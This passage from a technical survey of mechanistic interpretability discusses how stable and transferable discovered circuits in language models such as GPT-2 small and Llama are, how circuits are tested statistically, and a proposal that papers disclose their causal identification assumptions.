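A head may also reliably affect a model's output even though the content attributed to it does not transfer to other prompts. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) studied heads that Qwen2.5-7B needs for arithmetic with clock times. Restoring one head's output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82 percent of the damage from removing the selected heads. If that output represented "add", patching it from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should have made the model add. The patch raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209, but a control patch between prompts with the same operation produced a rise of 1.338. The head seems to transmit general context rather than the operation.

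Quirke ran the full set of controls in about 8 of 15 model-task combinations and found no clean transfer in any of them. Other components might still carry the operation in a reusable form.

Generalizing to another model is harder, because the weights differ too and a researcher first has to decide which components correspond. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) proposes several kinds of correspondence, including the stage of training at which a mechanism develops. That stage was very consistent between training runs with different random seeds.

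### How much discovered circuits vary

Before testing whether a circuit holds on new kinds of prompts, a researcher can check whether repeating the search finds the same circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) reports this check for edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). Patching each of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections separately is slow, so EAP-IG estimates every connection's effect from gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes. It averages these gradients over several points between the corrupted and the clean prompt.

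Some of the variation across prompts is real. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect was about half the mean. With estimates from a simpler gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

Méloux and colleagues tested how this affects circuits by drawing 100 datasets from the original prompts with replacement (bootstrap resampling) and repeating the search on each. They also tried newly generated datasets and paraphrased prompts. They measured the overlap between circuits with the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that occur in at least one.

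| Model and task | Bootstrap | New datasets | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, IOI | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, IOI | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, greater-than | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, subject-verb agreement | 0.66 | 0.80 | not tested |

Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes circuits more than generating new ones does. In the second row, the bootstrap circuits disagreed with the full model on 66 percent of prompts, and the circuits from new datasets on 15 percent. The datasets therefore probably differed in more than sampling, and the 0.39 describes circuits that mostly fail to match the full model. The result for GPT-2 small on IOI is better evidence of instability, because the bootstrap circuits there disagreed with the model on only 11 percent of prompts.

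Different search settings could produce very different circuits even when the error barely changed. For the greater-than task in an instruction-tuned Llama, six of seven configurations produced circuits with an error of 0.19 or 0.20, but the overlap of these circuits with the most typical circuit ranged from 0.09 to 1.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 across at least 100 bootstrap samples. They list bootstrap results for eight combinations of model and task, and only subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small meets this standard.

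*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) traces some of the instability to the scoring formula. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by the average gradient. The paper's alternative, conductance, multiplies the change at each step by the gradient at that step and sums the results. Suppose the output is the sum of the squares of two activations, which equal t² and √t when the input is a fraction t of the way from corrupted to clean. Noising either one lowers the output by 1. EAP-IG scores them 2/3 and 4/3, while conductance scores both 1. In the paper's experiments, circuits found with conductance overlapped at least as much between samples of 1,000 prompts as those found with EAP-IG.

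Even with a better formula, circuits still depended on wording. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each subject-verb prompt in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and the circuits in one group shared almost no connections with those in the other. Wu and colleagues conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is unlimited.

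Low overlap between circuits does not show that their computations differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) searched five Pythia models for circuits that copy repeated text, using common words in some searches and rare words in others. The 75 circuits they extracted looked specialized for the kind of word used to find them, but each worked about as well on the other kind. The connections shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99 percent of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. As a check, the researchers ran the same tests on small networks built to use two separate rules, and the tests did detect a difference.

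Rai and colleagues' results also suggest that overlap is a weak guide to whether circuits transfer. The median overlap was 0.45 for pairs of circuits that failed to transfer in either direction and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Measured overlap also depends on how ties are broken. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, found high overlap between the top ten heads of two models when they broke ties between equally scored heads by a fixed rule, and much lower overlap when they broke them at random. A claim that two prompts or models use different mechanisms should therefore rest on a transfer test.

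A circuit that every search finds can still be a poor explanation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put six published circuits through three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should each score higher than the other on about half of the prompts.
- **Independence:** once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
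- **Minimality:** removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing one that the researchers added at random.

Two circuits that people had compiled into networks passed all three tests. The IOI circuit failed all three, and Shi and colleagues could delete about 20 percent of its connections with little effect on its faithfulness. But the full IOI circuit was still significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90 percent of the model's connections. The equivalence test is strict, because a circuit that is always very slightly worse than the model fails it. The tests are better for finding a circuit's imperfections than for judging whether it is useful.

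### An audit of stated assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, examined whether papers state the identification assumptions their conclusions depend on. One coder assessed ten well-known papers and found that none had a section dedicated to these assumptions, six discussed them in part, and four did not discuss them at all. Five of the ten used a score such as faithfulness to support a causal claim without separately stating the assumptions behind the claim.

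Two coders then assessed 30 papers and again recorded no dedicated section. This adds little, because they worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, without the main text. Lin and Liu also chose the papers deliberately, so the counts cannot be used to estimate how common the omission is. The coders agreed 57 percent of the time on how far each paper disclosed its assumptions, with a kappa of 0.26 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement strengthens their case, since clear statements would be easy to code, but unclear coding rules could equally explain it.

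They propose that a paper should:

1. Say in the abstract whether it makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. Name the strategy that identifies the causal effect.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, provide a test, a sensitivity analysis or a description of what finding would count against it.
5. Explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

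Stating an assumption does not by itself make a conclusion more robust, because it changes no measurement. Han and colleagues, for instance, stated their assumptions, but their result still depended on an approximation that those assumptions did not cover. An author can also satisfy the fourth requirement without running any test. Lin and Liu present no evidence that findings from papers with stated assumptions hold up better, and they acknowledge that the sections could become boilerplate.

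Disclosing assumptions can still expose a claim that is too strong. When Lin and Liu apply their rule to the IOI paper, they list the assumption that the circuit includes every pathway for the task. Wang and colleagues could hardly have defended that assumption, because they let the MLPs run normally and used a 2 percent cut-off to choose the backup heads. Having to state it might have led them to make a narrower claim.

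Sensitivity analysis goes further by varying an assumption by a stated amount and reporting how much the conclusion changes. Méloux and colleagues recommend it for search settings and the strength of the corruption, and ask researchers to report when a circuit appears only under particular settings.

### Restating the claim about head 9.9

The statement "head 9.9 moves the name to the output" leaves out the comparison, the prompts and the state of the rest of the network. Using the measurements of Vaidyanathan and colleagues, a more precise version would be:

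*In GPT-2 small, on the tested IOI templates, inserting head 9.9's clean output into a run with three unrelated names raises the logit difference by about 2.6 on average.*

The estimand is the mean pure indirect effect (PIE). The intervention replaces the head's whole output and lets later layers respond. The equivalence class still includes several explanations, since the head could raise the logit of "Mary", lower the logit of "John", or influence another head that does either. The earlier evidence that this head copies names and acts directly on the logits favors the first explanation.

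| Assumption | Present evidence | Claim if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The effect is the same whatever the rest of the network does | it fails, since noising the head costs only 0.3 logits | the head can supply the name, but the answer seldom depends on it |
| A higher logit difference means that the head copied "Mary" | the head's weights copy names | the head helps to separate the two names in some way |
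| Later layers treat the patched state as they treat ordinary ones | untested for this patch | the result describes patched runs only |
| Other wordings give a similar effect | few IOI circuits transferred in both directions | the result holds for the listed templates only |

A researcher could stress-test the last assumption on passive sentences and sentences with three people. They would decide in advance that an average PIE below 1 logit counts against the claim, then measure the PIE on 200 prompt pairs of each kind.

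A sensitivity analysis shows how much the head's effect could vary across prompts before the claim fails. If the head has no effect on a share s of the new prompts and its usual effect on the rest, the average effect is 2.575 × (1 − s), which falls below 1 once s exceeds 61 percent. If the head instead lowers the logit difference by 1 on those prompts, the average falls below 1 once s exceeds 44 percent.

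Even if the claim passes, the label "name mover" may be too narrow. Méloux and colleagues ran 330 searches on the greater-than task, which has no personal names, and 84 percent of the resulting circuits included the connection from head 9.9 to the output. The head probably has a more general function, and moving names is one use of it.
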